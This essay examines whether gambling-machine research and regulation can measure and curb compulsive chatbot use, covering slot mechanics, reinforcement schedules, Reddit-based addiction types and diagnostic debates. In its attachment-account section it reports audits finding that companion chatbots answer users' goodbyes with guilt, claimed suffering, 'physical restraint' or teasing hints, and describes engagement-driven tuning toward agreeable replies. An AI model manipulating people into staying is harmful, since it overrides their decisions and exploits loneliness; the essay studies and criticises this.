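# Measuring compulsive use of AI chatbots with tools from gambling machine research and regulation

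## How gambling machines and chatbots work, and what compulsive use means

Compulsive use of an AI chatbot is use that a person repeatedly fails to control and continues despite harm. People hold open-ended conversations with chatbots such as ChatGPT, Replika and Character.AI, which run on large language models (software that learns from vast amounts of text to produce text of its own). Some users describe themselves as addicted, and psychologists, companies and lawmakers want ways to find out which users have a problem and what would help them.

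Researchers have measured compulsive gambling for decades, with instruments such as the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI), a nine-question survey, and regulators have tried limits, warnings and bans on particular design features. Much of this work concerns gambling machines, which are slot machines and similar devices, physical or online, that take repeated bets on random outcomes. Harrigan and Dixon, in *PAR Sheets, probabilities, and slot machine play*, cite an estimate that about 60% of slot machine revenue in Ontario came from problem gamblers, compared with 22% for casino table games. Lawmakers have begun to write similar rules for chatbots, including session limits and break reminders. Whether the tools developed for gambling work for chatbots depends on how the two products work and how one defines compulsive use.

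### The gambling machine

Harrigan and Dixon used a freedom-of-information law to obtain the manufacturer's design documents for four games in Ontario casinos, and then played the games for about 60 hours. The example here is one of these games, a five-reel video game called Lucky Larry's Lobstermania.

A small computer inside the machine, the random number generator, runs through number combinations all the time, whether or not anyone is playing. When the player presses the button, as the industry's trade body explains in the American Gaming Association's *Taking the Mystery Out of the Machine*, the combination of that instant fixes where every reel will stop. The spinning that follows is display. Lobstermania's reels carry 47, 46, 48, 50 and 50 symbols, which makes 259,440,000 possible outcomes. The processor compares the symbols with the paytable, the list of winning combinations and their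 prizes: for each credit staked on a line, two wild symbols pay 5 credits and five pay 10,000. It adds any prize to the player's credit meter, and the next press starts afresh, with the same odds as before. (Britain also has "compensated" machines, which vary the chance of a prize according to earlier results.)

Return to player is the share of all stakes that a machine pays back as prizes over a very large number of games. Ontario had approved versions of the game Lobstermania with returns from 85% to 96.2%, and players could not tell them apart by looking. At $1 a spin, $10 lasts an average of 67 spins on the 85% version and 263 on the 96.2% version. These percentages don't predict the result of an evening's play. *Return to player* (2020), a guide from the Gambling Commission, the British regulator, says the figure is usually measured over 10,000 games or more.

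You also can't tell from the return how often a machine pays. On the 92.5% version of Lobstermania, a player who bets on one line gets some payout on 5.25% of spins, and a player who bets on all 15 lines gets one on 33.52%. Out of 100 spins on 15 lines, roughly 66 pay nothing, 20 pay less than the stake, and 13 pay the stake or more. The machine plays winning lights and sounds even when the payout is less than the stake. Such spins are called losses disguised as wins, and *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* (Barton, Yazdani and colleagues, 2017) links them to players overestimating their winnings. Designers can also arrange the symbols so that near misses, losing outcomes that look close to a win, turn up more often.

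Then there is speed. Harrigan and Dixon timed about 10 spins a minute on machines with physical reels and 20 on video machines, and a stop button roughly halves the length of a spin. Speed matters because the average loss is a simple product:

loss per hour = spins per hour × stake × (1 − return to player)

A Lobstermania player who makes 1,200 spins an hour at the maximum stake of $3.75 bets $4,500 an hour and loses $337.50 of it on average. Time on a gambling machine therefore corresponds to a known average loss, which is one reason gambling researchers can treat time as informative.

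### Variable-ratio reinforcement

Psychologists call a consequence reinforcing if it makes the behaviour before it more likely to recur. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner held that much of gambling is explained by the schedule of reinforcement, which is the pattern in which reinforcement arrives. On a variable-ratio schedule, a reward comes after an unpredictable number of actions.

Imagine two machines that both pay, on average, once in three presses. The first pays on exactly every third press. A player who has just won knows that the next two presses will not pay, so a win is a natural place to stop, and if a third press fails to pay, the player can see at once that something has changed. On the second machine, each press has a one-in-three chance of paying, so no press is a better place to stop than any other. Five presses in a row will all lose 13% of the time, or (2/3)⁵, and even ten in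 a row will lose nearly 2% of the time, so a player would need a long losing run to notice that the machine had stopped paying. This is a common explanation of why behaviour on such a schedule fades slowly once the rewards end. A schedule with a constant chance on every press is called "random-ratio", the term Harrigan and Dixon use for gambling machines. It is one kind of variable-ratio schedule, a broader category that also includes a machine set to pay after one press, then five, then two, then four.

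Harrigan and Dixon quote a 1953 passage in which Skinner wrote that "the long-term net gain or loss is almost irrelevant" to the schedule's effectiveness. They note that he did not explain why some people gamble at problematic levels and others do not, and his account leaves the same question open for chatbot use. They suggest that part of the reason may be that the same game can put frequent and infrequent gamblers on different schedules. For instance, Lobstermania's bonus round comes up so rarely that only people who play a lot will learn to get excited when they see it.

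### The chatbot

A chatbot user writes or speaks, and the model builds a reply piece by piece, choosing each piece at random from a range of likely continuations. The same message can therefore produce different replies, and many products have a button that regenerates the last reply. Most products have some form of memory, which stores details from earlier conversations and feeds them back to the model later. Some send notifications that invite the user to return. *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (Psychiatric Times, 2026) reports that most companion apps are free at first and charge a subscription for features such as voice calls and image generation. Users on a flat subscription pay nothing extra for each message.

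A gambling session ends when the gambler runs out of money, if not before. A chatbot conversation has no such limit, so where a session starts and stops depends on the rule used to define it. Suppose somebody chats for twenty minutes, cooks for twenty-five and chats for another ten. Under a rule that ends a session after thirty minutes of inactivity, this is one session of fifty-five minutes, but under a ten-minute rule it is two sessions, of twenty and ten minutes.

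Companion chatbots are offered or used mainly for company, emotional support or role-play. They typically have names and personalities that the user can adjust. Assistant chatbots are mainly for information and tasks. The distinction depends more on how people use a chatbot than on which product it is. Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026) observe in *Tool or Companion?* that people seek companionship both from purpose-built apps such as Replika and from general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A rule that covers only products sold as companions would therefore miss some people who use chatbots for companionship.

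What users do can also change what the chatbot produces. A company can collect ratings of replies, train a second model to predict which replies users will rate highly, and adjust the chatbot to produce more of them. If users tend to prefer replies that agree with them, the chatbot will agree more often. Companies can also use retention data, the record of who comes back. A company gives half its users one version and half another, counts how many return after a week, and keeps the version that did better. If that version was warmer and ended each reply with a question, the company has selected for a feature that prolongs conversation, perhaps without intending to. How far companies do this is a separate question. The psychiatrist Allen Frances, in Psychiatric Times' *Chatbot Addiction and Its Impact on Psychiatric Diagnosis* (2025), calls engagement the highest priority of chatbot programming,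 but he offers little evidence for this.

### From heavy use to harm

Much of the confusion in this field comes from conflating things that can occur separately, such as heavy use and habit. Suppose Ruth, a freelance translator, keeps an assistant chatbot open for five hours every working day to check terminology. This is heavy use, even if it only does her good. After some months, she opens the program each morning as she sits down, before she has anything to ask. This is habit, behaviour that a cue sets off without much thought. When her connection fails for a day, she isn't bothered and uses dictionaries instead.

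Then her marriage ends, and she begins talking to the chatbot about herself in the evenings. By the definition above, she now has a companion chatbot, though she has installed nothing new. The conversations steady her, and when an update changes the chatbot's manner, she is miserable for a week. She has become emotionally dependent, in that she relies on the chatbot for comfort and losing it causes distress, but she still goes to bed at eleven when she means to. By winter, her use is compulsive. She resolves to stop at eleven but carries on until three. She deletes the app on Sunday, reinstalls it on Monday, and does the same the next week, knowing that the lost sleep is making her miss deadlines. The harm is the missed deadlines and the client who leaves. Harm can also happen without compulsion, since one bad translation on her first day with the chatbot could have lost her the same client.

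Real users show at least parts of this pattern. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review, includes a Norwegian study of 25 Replika users in which updates and glitches set off grief over the lost bond. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries on addictive chatbot use. Among the cases that could be assigned a type, 125 centred on role-play, 86 on companionship and 13 on the endless pursuit of information. Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55% described the chatbot as dominating the person's thoughts or behaviour, but only 23% described failed attempts to cut down. People leave things out of Reddit posts that a clinical interview might bring out, but failed control is the core of compulsive use, and most of these self-described addicts did not mention it.

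Researchers use these terms more loosely than Ruth's case suggests they need to. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies and found that some papers treated "dependence", "addiction" and "overreliance" as synonyms while others contrasted them. They sort the field into compulsive use, emotional dependence and cognitive overreliance, which means handing over one's own thinking to the system. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, instead arranges the terms in a pyramid, with problematic use at the base, dependence above it and addiction at the top, each level including the one below. But Vasiliu says that problematic use involves impairment or distress and that dependence need not involve clear impairment, so it is hard to see how dependence always includes problematic use. Ruth, who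 was dependent but coping in the autumn, has no obvious place on the pyramid. It seems better to ask about use, attachment and effect on functioning separately, as clinicians do under *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI*, which has a heading for each.

### The diagnostic position

An open definition of behavioural addiction, which *The relationship between mental well-being and dysregulated gaming* turns into survey questions, requires repeated behaviour that causes significant, functionally impairing harm or distress, that the person does not reduce, and that persists over time, so heavy use alone does not qualify. A related definition in *Psychometric properties of the Maladaptive Daydreaming Scale* also excludes behaviour that is explained by an underlying disorder, wilfully chosen, intense but not impairing, or a way of coping. Many of the users in Shen and colleagues'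 sample turned to chatbots to escape stress or to get something like therapy, and a strict reading of the coping exclusion could rule them out however severe the harm.

Formal diagnosis relies on two manuals. The American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5, published in 2013 and revised in 2022, includes gambling disorder but lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition that needs further study. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 includes both gambling disorder and gaming disorder. Their criteria for gaming differ, which matters to anyone who borrows them. The DSM-5 proposal requires any five of nine criteria within twelve months, so a person could qualify without having lost control over their gaming. In ICD-11, the core features are impaired control, giving gaming increasing priority over other activities, and continuing to play despite negative consequences.

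Neither manual contains a chatbot disorder, as Vasiliu confirmed in May 2026, and the most recent evidence gives little reason to add one. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reported on 2 December that a review led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo had found that existing studies do not show either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. The review covers only 12 original studies and is not meant to be exhaustive, so its finding is better read as a lack of proof than as evidence that neither exists. In 2025, Frances thought it "far too early" for a diagnosis of chatbot disorder. Some clinicians nevertheless already treat patients as if they had an addiction, according to *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026). The American Psychiatric Association has announced plans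 for a new edition of its manual, so the position may change.

### Two tests of transfer

With no agreed diagnosis to check against, a tool from gambling research has to be justified in another way. A measure has to capture the same thing in chatbot users as in gamblers. Time spent easily fails this test, because an hour at Lobstermania costs a predictable amount on average, whereas Ruth's five hours of terminology were her job. Questionnaires and diagnostic criteria can also fail, but less visibly. *Validation of the DSM-5 internet gaming disorder framework for clinical diagnosis* applied the ICD-11 gaming criteria to social media users and found that they caught every case of problematic use, but it checked them against a diagnosis based on the same criteria, which made that result almost certain.

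Gambling trials of an intervention are evidence that it would help chatbot users only if it acts on a mechanism that chatbots also have. An intervention that doesn't could still help in some other way, but that would need separate evidence. Slower spins reduce a gambler's losses because the formula for loss includes spins per hour. A spending limit also acts on losses, but a chatbot user with a flat-rate subscription spends nothing extra by sending more messages, so there is no extra spending to limit. A limit could work on an app that sells messages or images individually. A reminder to take a break is a better candidate for chatbots in general, since people may well become absorbed in a conversation much as they do in a game.

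## The view that product design causes compulsive use

The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll made the best-known argument that gambling machines cause compulsive play in *Addiction by Design* (2012). Absorption is central to her argument. She did research in Las Vegas on and off between 1992 and 2007. She attended Gamblers Anonymous meetings, interned at a clinic for problem gamblers, and interviewed people who design and market the machines.

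### The machine zone

One of the gamblers Schüll met, a hotel reservations clerk called Mollie, played video poker in two-day binges that used up whole paychecks, and cashed in her life insurance to keep going. Mollie told Schüll that she wasn't playing to win. She put her winnings back into the machine because she wanted to stay in the "machine zone", where nothing else mattered. Other gamblers compared the state to a trance or being on autopilot. For Sharon, a card dealer, machine play was "one of the few places I'm certain about anything", since she would either win or lose and could then carry on. Her testimony fits poorly with the view that suspense over an uncertain prize explains compulsive play. So does the case of a gambler whom Schüll describes in MIT News' *Understanding gambling addiction*, who found jackpots irritating because she had to wait while the machine added them up.

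The industry calls what such players want "time-on-device". Schüll argues that companies provide it by tuning the machines' structural characteristics, the built-in features that shape how people use a product. A player at a machine has no dealer or horse race to wait for and can finish a game every three or four seconds. The newer video slots pay small amounts often instead of large amounts rarely, which gives players money to keep playing. At trade shows, people in the industry talked openly about how to get customers to play longer and faster, though most of those she interviewed strictly distinguished that aim from addiction.

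Schüll attributes addiction to "the dynamic interaction" between gambler and machine, not to the machine alone. She borrows from the addiction researcher Howard Shaffer the idea that addiction can develop when repeatedly using something reliably changes a person's mental state in a way they want. Both sides matter because some people are more vulnerable than others, and some products change people's state faster and more reliably than others. But she holds designers more responsible, because Mollie used the machine to manage only her own mood, while a designer decides how the machine will work for thousands of strangers doing the same. A manager at the manufacturer IGT defended designers by telling Schüll that they think about beating competitors, not about addiction, which she took as an illustration of the problem.

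Her interviews can't establish how much the machines contribute to compulsive play. Most of the gamblers called themselves addicts, and she met the majority through Gamblers Anonymous or the clinic. They can describe compulsive play well, but their accounts don't show how many people play the same machines without trouble. She was struck that a waitress who played nickel machines and a businessman who played dollar machines described the experience in almost the same words. The similarity may come from the machines or from the shared vocabulary of recovery groups.

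A 2002 study that Schüll cites is stronger evidence. Regular players of video gambling devices became addicted in about one year, compared with three and a half years for other gamblers. This held even for people who had previously gambled regularly in other ways without problems, which counts against the explanation that people prone to compulsive gambling simply prefer machines. The comparison covers how quickly players developed problems, but not how many did. The American Gaming Association, in a 2010 white paper that Schüll quotes, attributed the problem to individuals, not products. An Australian federal commission concluded in the same year that the technology, the venues and easy access were as much to blame as gamblers' own traits.

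Schüll's argument implies that slower machines may not help the people she studied. In the MIT interview, she called the idea of slowing machines down "wrongheaded", because gamblers may just play for longer with the same money. Slower spins protect people who go home at a set time, which Mollie didn't do. The Lobstermania player who loses an average of $337.50 an hour at full speed would lose half as much per hour at half speed. But if she brings $675 and stays until it is gone, she loses all of it on either machine, in about two hours on the fast one or four on the slow one.

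### Regulating the product before the player

Public-health researchers also focus on the product, but they argue from its effects on populations. They object to "responsible gambling", an approach in which companies and governments offer information, voluntary limits and self-exclusion (a user's request to be barred for a fixed period) but leave individuals responsible for gambling safely. *When the Fun Stops, Stop*, an analysis of a British campaign of this kind, describes the complaint that the approach diverts attention from how companies recruit and retain gamblers.

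Wardle, Degenhardt and colleagues (2024), in *The Lancet Public Health Commission on gambling*, pooled surveys from around the world. They estimated that gambling disorder could affect 15.8% of adults who use online casino or slot products and 8.9% of those who bet on sports. Among adolescents using these products, the figures were 26.4% and 16.3%. They recommended that governments regulate each product in proportion to its risk, judged by its characteristics, and set mandatory limits that apply to everyone. The gap between products could be due to their design, but it could also arise because people with a gambling problem gravitate towards online slots, so the percentages don't measure how much design contributes.

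The other reason for starting with the product is that most of the harm may fall on people without a diagnosis. *Gamblers' perceptions of responsibility for gambling harm* cites research from the Australian state of Victoria in 2018/19, in which people outside the high-risk and "problem" categories experienced 70% of the harms that gamblers reported. For example, among 1,000 gamblers, 20 might have a severe problem and suffer 15 harms each, while 350 others suffer two each. The 20 would account for 300 harms and the 350 for 700. A treatment that cured all 20 would prevent 300 harms, while a change to the product that spared each of the 350 just one harm would prevent 350. This way of counting treats a regretted evening and a lost house as one harm each, so it probably understates the importance of the severe cases.

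Psychologists Field and Gaskell (2025) make a related criticism of their own field in *Reducing gambling harm requires a balanced focus on commercial factors, individual differences*. They point out that models of gambling addiction usually present poor inhibition and hasty decisions as stable traits of the gambler, and suggest that the product may cause or worsen both. If so, someone who does badly on tests of these traits after years of machine play might have done better before they started. Field and Gaskell call for studies of this but don't report any. They nevertheless already prefer restrictions on harmful features to treatment that teaches people to withstand them.

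In *Addiction and organization studies*, Ronzani and colleagues (2026) extend the argument from gambling to platforms such as TikTok and Instagram, which they say companies design to be hard to stop using. For chatbots, the Center for Democracy and Technology (2026), an American advocacy group, has examined "dark patterns", deceptive or manipulative design choices that may undermine users' autonomy or well-being. It attributes risks such as emotional dependence partly to the underlying models and partly to interface design. An evaluator who takes this approach would inspect the chatbot and change it for all users before trying to identify the ones in trouble. This requires knowing which features to inspect, and there are two main accounts of what keeps people talking to a chatbot.

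### The reward account

According to the reward account, people continue because every message gets an immediate, satisfying reply, the next reply will be different, and the conversation never ends. Shen and colleagues summarise a 2025 paper by two of them, Karen Shen and Dongwook Yoon, as listing features that might encourage addiction: replies that vary even when the prompt doesn't, replies that appear at once, notifications, and an empathetic and agreeable manner. The agreeable manner fits an attachment explanation equally well. The list was theoretical, so the team looked on Reddit to find out what users blamed.

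The researchers searched 14 Reddit forums, some about AI, some about addiction and some general, for posts written between ChatGPT's release and April 2025. A language model ranked the posts in each forum by similarity to a query such as "addiction", and the lead researcher read the top 100 and kept the relevant ones. With up to three of the most popular comments on each post, this made 794 entries. Three coders developed a set of categories using 50 entries, then independently coded another 85. Their agreement was 0.69 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Most disagreements were over people who discussed chatbot addiction without saying that they had it, so the team excluded such entries, and agreement on a further 78 rose to 0.78. The coders then divided the remaining 581 among themselves. Of the 794 entries, 334 qualified.

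Shen and colleagues call the common factor the "AI Genie", meaning that users can get exactly what they want with minimal effort. They distinguish three types of addiction.

- **Escapist role-play** (125 cases). The user becomes immersed in fictional worlds, often with several characters, and may prefer them to real life. Users in this group blamed customisation (22 entries) and the ability to run many chats at once (6). Another 22 mentioned maladaptive daydreaming, which is fantasising so much that it interferes with daily life. One of them said that a chatbot modelled on a public figure had made a long-standing habit far more intense.
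- **Pseudosocial companion** (86 cases). The user treats the chatbot as a friend or partner. The features at issue were agreeableness (13) and design that presents the chatbot as having feelings (11), and 23 entries mentioned loneliness.
- **Epistemic rabbit hole** (13 cases). The user asks one question after another and neglects other things, sometimes while believing that this is productive. Two entries blamed the speed of the answers.

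The role-play and rabbit-hole types fit the reward account best, but their reward differs from a gambling machine's. About two-thirds of 15-line spins on Lobstermania pay nothing, whereas a chatbot gives users roughly what they ask for almost every time. In the posts, users complain far more about abundance than about suspense. One user found the variety of new responses more addictive than ordinary browsing, which is more like gambling. On the whole, though, the AI Genie is closer to Sharon's reason for playing, which was the certainty of being able to continue, than to variable-ratio reinforcement.

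The posts suggest hypotheses about design but are poorly suited to testing them. Everyone in the sample had already described their own use as addictive, and there was no comparison group. If 22 role-players blame customisation, we don't know how many contented role-players customise just as much. The search terms, which included "hooked" and "obsession", favoured people who already saw their use this way, and selecting top comments favoured popular opinions. Users can also blame only the features they notice. Someone whose app had switched without notice to a version that ends each reply with a question might attribute the extra hours to loneliness. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they studied how users describe their experience, but they also conclude that their work is evidence for chatbot addiction as a distinct phenomenon, a claim that needs more support than self-descriptions.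 In UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), Yoon goes further and says that deliberate decisions by some companies keep users online regardless of their health, but Reddit posts can't show what a company intended.

### The attachment account

The most telling example in the Reddit study is the message Character.AI shows users who try to delete their account, which warns that they will lose "the love that we shared" along with their chats. One user called it manipulative and pointed to the word "we". According to the attachment explanation, people keep using the chatbot because it simulates closeness, which makes leaving feel like abandoning or losing somebody. Gambling machines have nothing similar, because people don't feel rude when they walk away from one.

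De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied the moment when users say goodbye. They first found that between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations in three sets contained a farewell, and that longer conversations were more likely to have one. They then audited six popular companion apps, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to play the user. It exchanged four messages with each chatbot, then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers repeated this 200 times per app and judged whether each reply to the farewell was manipulative.

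PolyBuzz had the highest share of manipulative replies, at 59%, followed by Talkie (57%), Replika (31%), Character.ai (26.5%) and Chai (13.5%). The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness product from a public benefit corporation, had none. The headline figure of 37.4% is the average without Flourish; the average across all six apps is 31%. The most common tactic, used in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, the chatbot implied that it would suffer, pressed the user to answer a question, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back. In a few, it ignored the farewell.

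Some of these replies are worse than others. The researchers later illustrated the "leaving too soon" kind with "You're leaving already? We were just starting to get to know each other!", which a friendly stranger might say. It is also unclear who is responsible, because De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether such replies come from developers' instructions or emerge from training. Characters on Character.ai are written by users, so some of the clinginess may come from the users who wrote them, although the company decides which characters to promote. One person in the Reddit sample fell in love with a character called "Clingy GF" after the app recommended it.

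To test whether the replies keep people chatting, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot called Jessie. Each participant then chose one of three farewells and received one of six replies at random, five manipulative and one neutral. They could then leave or chat for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the farewell | Average further messages | Average further seconds |
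|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| Hint at something the user would miss | 3.60 | 98 |
| Physical restraint | 1.59 | 63 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| Plea that the chatbot needs the user | 0.93 | 42 |

All five manipulative replies prolonged the chat. The hint ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") had the largest effect, which De Freitas and colleagues report as up to 14 times more messages. It added between three and four messages and less than a minute and a half to the chat. Part of the effect is almost automatic, because people naturally ask what the "one more thing" is, while a neutral goodbye invites no answer. The participants also said goodbye because the experiment told them to, so the extra messages don't show that they failed to carry out their own decision to leave.

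The results on motive are harder to reconcile with the attachment account. Participants rated how the reply had made them feel. Curiosity helped explain the effect of the hint, and anger helped explain the extra messages after all five replies. Guilt and enjoyment explained neither effect. The neediest reply, in which Jessie said "I exist solely for you" and begged the user to stay, produced the smallest increase. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation, so its effect did not seem to depend on a developing bond. The best experimental evidence that companion chatbots keep departing users talking therefore supports an explanation closer to the reward account, since an unanswered question works much like a promised reward.

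However, some evidence supports a social mechanism. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued and found that 75% of participants repeated that they were leaving and 43% replied politely, including many whom Jessie had just "grabbed" by the arm. Jessie was also a stranger to the participants, so De Freitas and colleagues expected little guilt, and the experiment cannot rule out guilt in someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

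They also asked whether such replies make people resentful. A separate group of 1,137 people imagined using a companion app and read a single exchange. Their average intention to stop using the app, on a 100-point scale, was 46 after a neutral reply, 70 after the needy plea, 74 after the restraint and 43 after the hint, which was not significantly different from neutral. These are predictions about an imaginary app, so they are weak evidence of what real users do later. Some participants in the Jessie experiment complained on Reddit, unprompted, that the chatbot had been "clingy" or "possessive". If the pattern holds for real users, companies can't rely on complaints or cancellations to detect the hint, the most effective tactic, because people barely object to it.

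### What would distinguish the two accounts

Both accounts predict long conversations, so total time isn't evidence for one over the other. They make different predictions about when the urge to keep chatting begins, what happens when a chatbot becomes unavailable, and which changes help.

| | Reward account | Attachment account |
|---|---|---|
| When the pull develops | From the first session | Over weeks or months with one chatbot |
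| If that chatbot disappears | The user switches to another that is as fast and varied | The user grieves, and a replacement doesn't satisfy |
| Changes that should reduce use | Slower replies, fewer alternative replies, natural stopping points | No claims to have feelings, neutral goodbyes |
| Where to look for problems | Assistant and companion chatbots alike | Mainly where people use a chatbot for company |
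| What an evaluator would measure | Reply speed, regenerated replies, number of parallel chats | Replies to farewells, distress during outages, wording of deletion screens |

Among Reddit entries that mentioned symptoms, 36% of those in the companion group described trouble managing their emotions, compared with 17% in the role-play group. Of 19 role-play entries about replacing the chatbot with a hobby or another outlet, such as writing or gaming, 18 called it helpful. All four companion users who tried to build real relationships said it helped, while all three role-players who tried it said it didn't. That comparison rests on only seven posts, but it is what one would expect if role-players mainly miss the stories and companion users mainly miss the company, in which case each account may be right about different people.

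If so, the remedies should differ too. 404 Media's *New study reveals the manipulative dark patterns of AI chatbots* reports that researchers recommend that chatbots not use simulated distress or guilt by default when users try to end a conversation, and that users be able to remove the social and emotional layers. These changes would do little for a person who asks an assistant chatbot questions until four in the morning. Showing people their time spent, which the same researchers suggest, could help either group. But Shen and colleagues found that users whose habit had grown often described using chatbots for more purposes or in more parallel chats, and only some described longer hours, so an evaluator who tracked only hours might miss the change.

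A company could test both accounts by randomly assigning its existing users to three groups for two months. One group would get neutral goodbyes, another would get slower replies and no button for regenerating them, and the third would keep the app unchanged. Total use would be easiest to record, but how often people stay past a time they had set themselves is a better measure because it is closer to failed control. If neutral goodbyes helped mainly the users who had been with one companion for months, that would favour the attachment account, but if they helped newcomers just as much, curiosity or politeness would be a more likely explanation.

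## The view that the comparison with gambling misleads

Four arguments suggest that gambling is a poor guide to chatbots, and some of them are much harder to answer than others.

### Nothing at stake

A gambler risks money on an outcome that chance decides, and the machine's return to player ensures that players as a group lose. Someone with a flat subscription to a chatbot risks nothing by sending another message, even if the reply is worse than the last one. Gamblers who chase losses keep playing because they are behind, and it is hard to see an equivalent in a conversation.

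Time spent talking to a chatbot may also benefit the user. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, cites studies in which talking to a chatbot reduced loneliness, depression or anxiety. It also cites a survey in which nearly 40% of teenagers who used AI companions said they had carried social skills over to real relationships. The studies are small and cover days or weeks. In one study of chatbots trained to treat mental health conditions, symptoms improved after two months, but the benefit was negligible after three.

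The best reply is that people can lose control of an activity without staking anything. The psychologist Mark Griffiths treats loss chasing as peculiar to gambling. In *Behavioural addiction and substance addiction should be defined by their similarities* (2017), he defines addiction by six components that all addictions share: salience (the activity dominates the person's thoughts and behaviour), mood modification, tolerance (needing more of it for the same effect), withdrawal, conflict with the rest of life, and relapse. None of them requires a stake, and neither does gaming disorder in ICD-11. Even Mollie, the video poker player in Schüll's book, wanted time at the machine more than winnings, so her stakes better explain how much damage she did than why she couldn't stop.

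The argument is therefore a weak reason to think that chatbot use can't be compulsive. It is a much better objection to borrowing gambling's measures, since chatbot use has no equivalent of loss per hour to show whether Ruth's evening harmed her. The argument also doesn't apply to apps that do take stakes. *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation*, a 2025 paper from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, opposes most restrictions on companion chatbots. But it accepts that gambling-like features such as loot boxes, which have random contents, exploit children's inability to see that a company is manipulating them into spending money or time.

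### Enthusiasm mistaken for illness

Researchers can make almost any popular activity look addictive by taking the criteria for drug or alcohol addiction, replacing the drug with the activity, and giving the resulting questionnaire to students. Absorbing activities occupy people's thoughts and tend to take up more time as people get into them, so some students will score highly, and the researchers can report a new addiction. Billieux, Schimmenti and colleagues (2015) warned in *Are we overpathologizing everyday life?* that this "confirmatory" approach could produce an unlimited list of addictions. A 2013 paper had already raised the possibility of an addiction to Argentine tango.

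Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, made the same objection to research on "ChatGPT addiction". They counted at least four scales for it, all with criteria borrowed from substance use disorders. In their view, calling a behaviour addictive requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and functional impairment, and the existing studies didn't provide it. They feared that the label would lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation. Researchers have published a good deal since, but almost all of the 37 studies that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed are surveys, and the objection can't be answered with more surveys of the same kind.

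The most useful evidence for the critique comes from research on social media. *Salience and tolerance are not indicators of problematic social media use* (Ciudad-Fernández, Fournier and colleagues, 2025) analyses two popular questionnaires completed by 2,761 students in Valencia and Madrid (average age nearly 15). It divides Griffiths's components into core criteria (mood modification, withdrawal, conflict and relapse) and peripheral ones (salience and tolerance). A typical salience question asks how often social media, or plans for using it, have been on your mind. Higher scores on the core criteria went with more depression, anxiety and loneliness, while higher scores on the peripheral criteria went with less of all three and with more life satisfaction and self-esteem. A total score therefore combines answers associated with worse well-being and answers associated with better well-being.

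If the statistical model estimated both effects together, as such models usually do, preoccupied teenagers did better only when compared with teenagers who had similar core scores. They may not be happier than other teenagers on average. Earlier studies of the same distinction had mixed results. One found that both kinds of criteria had similar links with stress and anxiety, while two others found no link between the peripheral criteria and psychological symptoms.

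If the distinction holds for chatbots, it weakens some of the evidence for chatbot addiction. In the Reddit posts that Shen and colleagues analysed, for example, salience was much more common than failed attempts to cut down. In her first months, Ruth would have agreed that she often planned how to use the chatbot, because that planning was part of her job.

Griffiths answers the charge of over-diagnosis by noting that his model requires all six components, which very few people have. He blames inflated figures on questionnaires that set a lower threshold. Under his model, an enthusiast who shows only salience and tolerance would not count as addicted. However, this does not defend the questionnaires that researchers actually use.

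A more general reply is that bad criteria don't show that nobody has the condition. The same dispute arose over gaming. *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11* notes that many gamers have peripheral symptoms without any pathological involvement. The World Health Organization still recognized the disorder, but it left preoccupation and tolerance out of the central criteria and kept impaired control and harm. Replying to the 2025 critique, Shen and colleagues argue that leaving real problems undiagnosed also hurts people, and they point to users who report conflict and relapse. Those reports show that some people believe they have been harmed, but not how many or how badly, so the demand for better evidence of impairment is still justified.

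### Distress as the cause

Many studies find that people who use chatbots compulsively or depend on them emotionally are lonelier or more depressed than others. For instance, *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* cites evidence that Danish high school students who had friend-like conversations with chatbots were lonelier and felt less supported than non-users. This difference alone doesn't show that the chatbots made them lonely.

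Suppose, though, that chatbots have no effect on loneliness. Of 1,000 students, 200 are lonely, and 40% of the lonely students take up a companion chatbot, compared with 10% of the rest. Half of the 160 users are then lonely, compared with 14% of the 840 non-users. A survey would show a large gap between the groups even though no chatbot had made anyone lonelier. Most of the studies in Dagnino and colleagues' review surveyed people only once, so they can't distinguish this situation from one in which chatbots made people lonelier.

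The right response depends on whether loneliness drives the use or the use causes loneliness. If loneliness drives the use, a time limit takes away a comfort without reducing the loneliness. The use may also subside on its own when the person's life improves. *Concordance between gambling disorder, alcohol use disorder, and other behavioural addictions* cites a five-year study in which excessive involvement in several activities was often temporary.

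One reply is that the origin of a habit doesn't decide whether it is an addiction. *How can we conceptualize behavioral addiction without pathologizing common behaviors* (Kardefelt-Winther, Heeren and colleagues, 2017) proposed the exclusions for coping and underlying disorders that would rule out many chatbot users. Griffiths objects that the same exclusions would rule out most alcoholics, since people often drink to cope or because they are depressed. He adds that one of the paper's co-authors had helped write a well-known model in which some gambling addiction results from other disorders. The reply seems right. The end of Ruth's marriage explains why she began her evening conversations, but she still can't stop at eleven, and her client has left.

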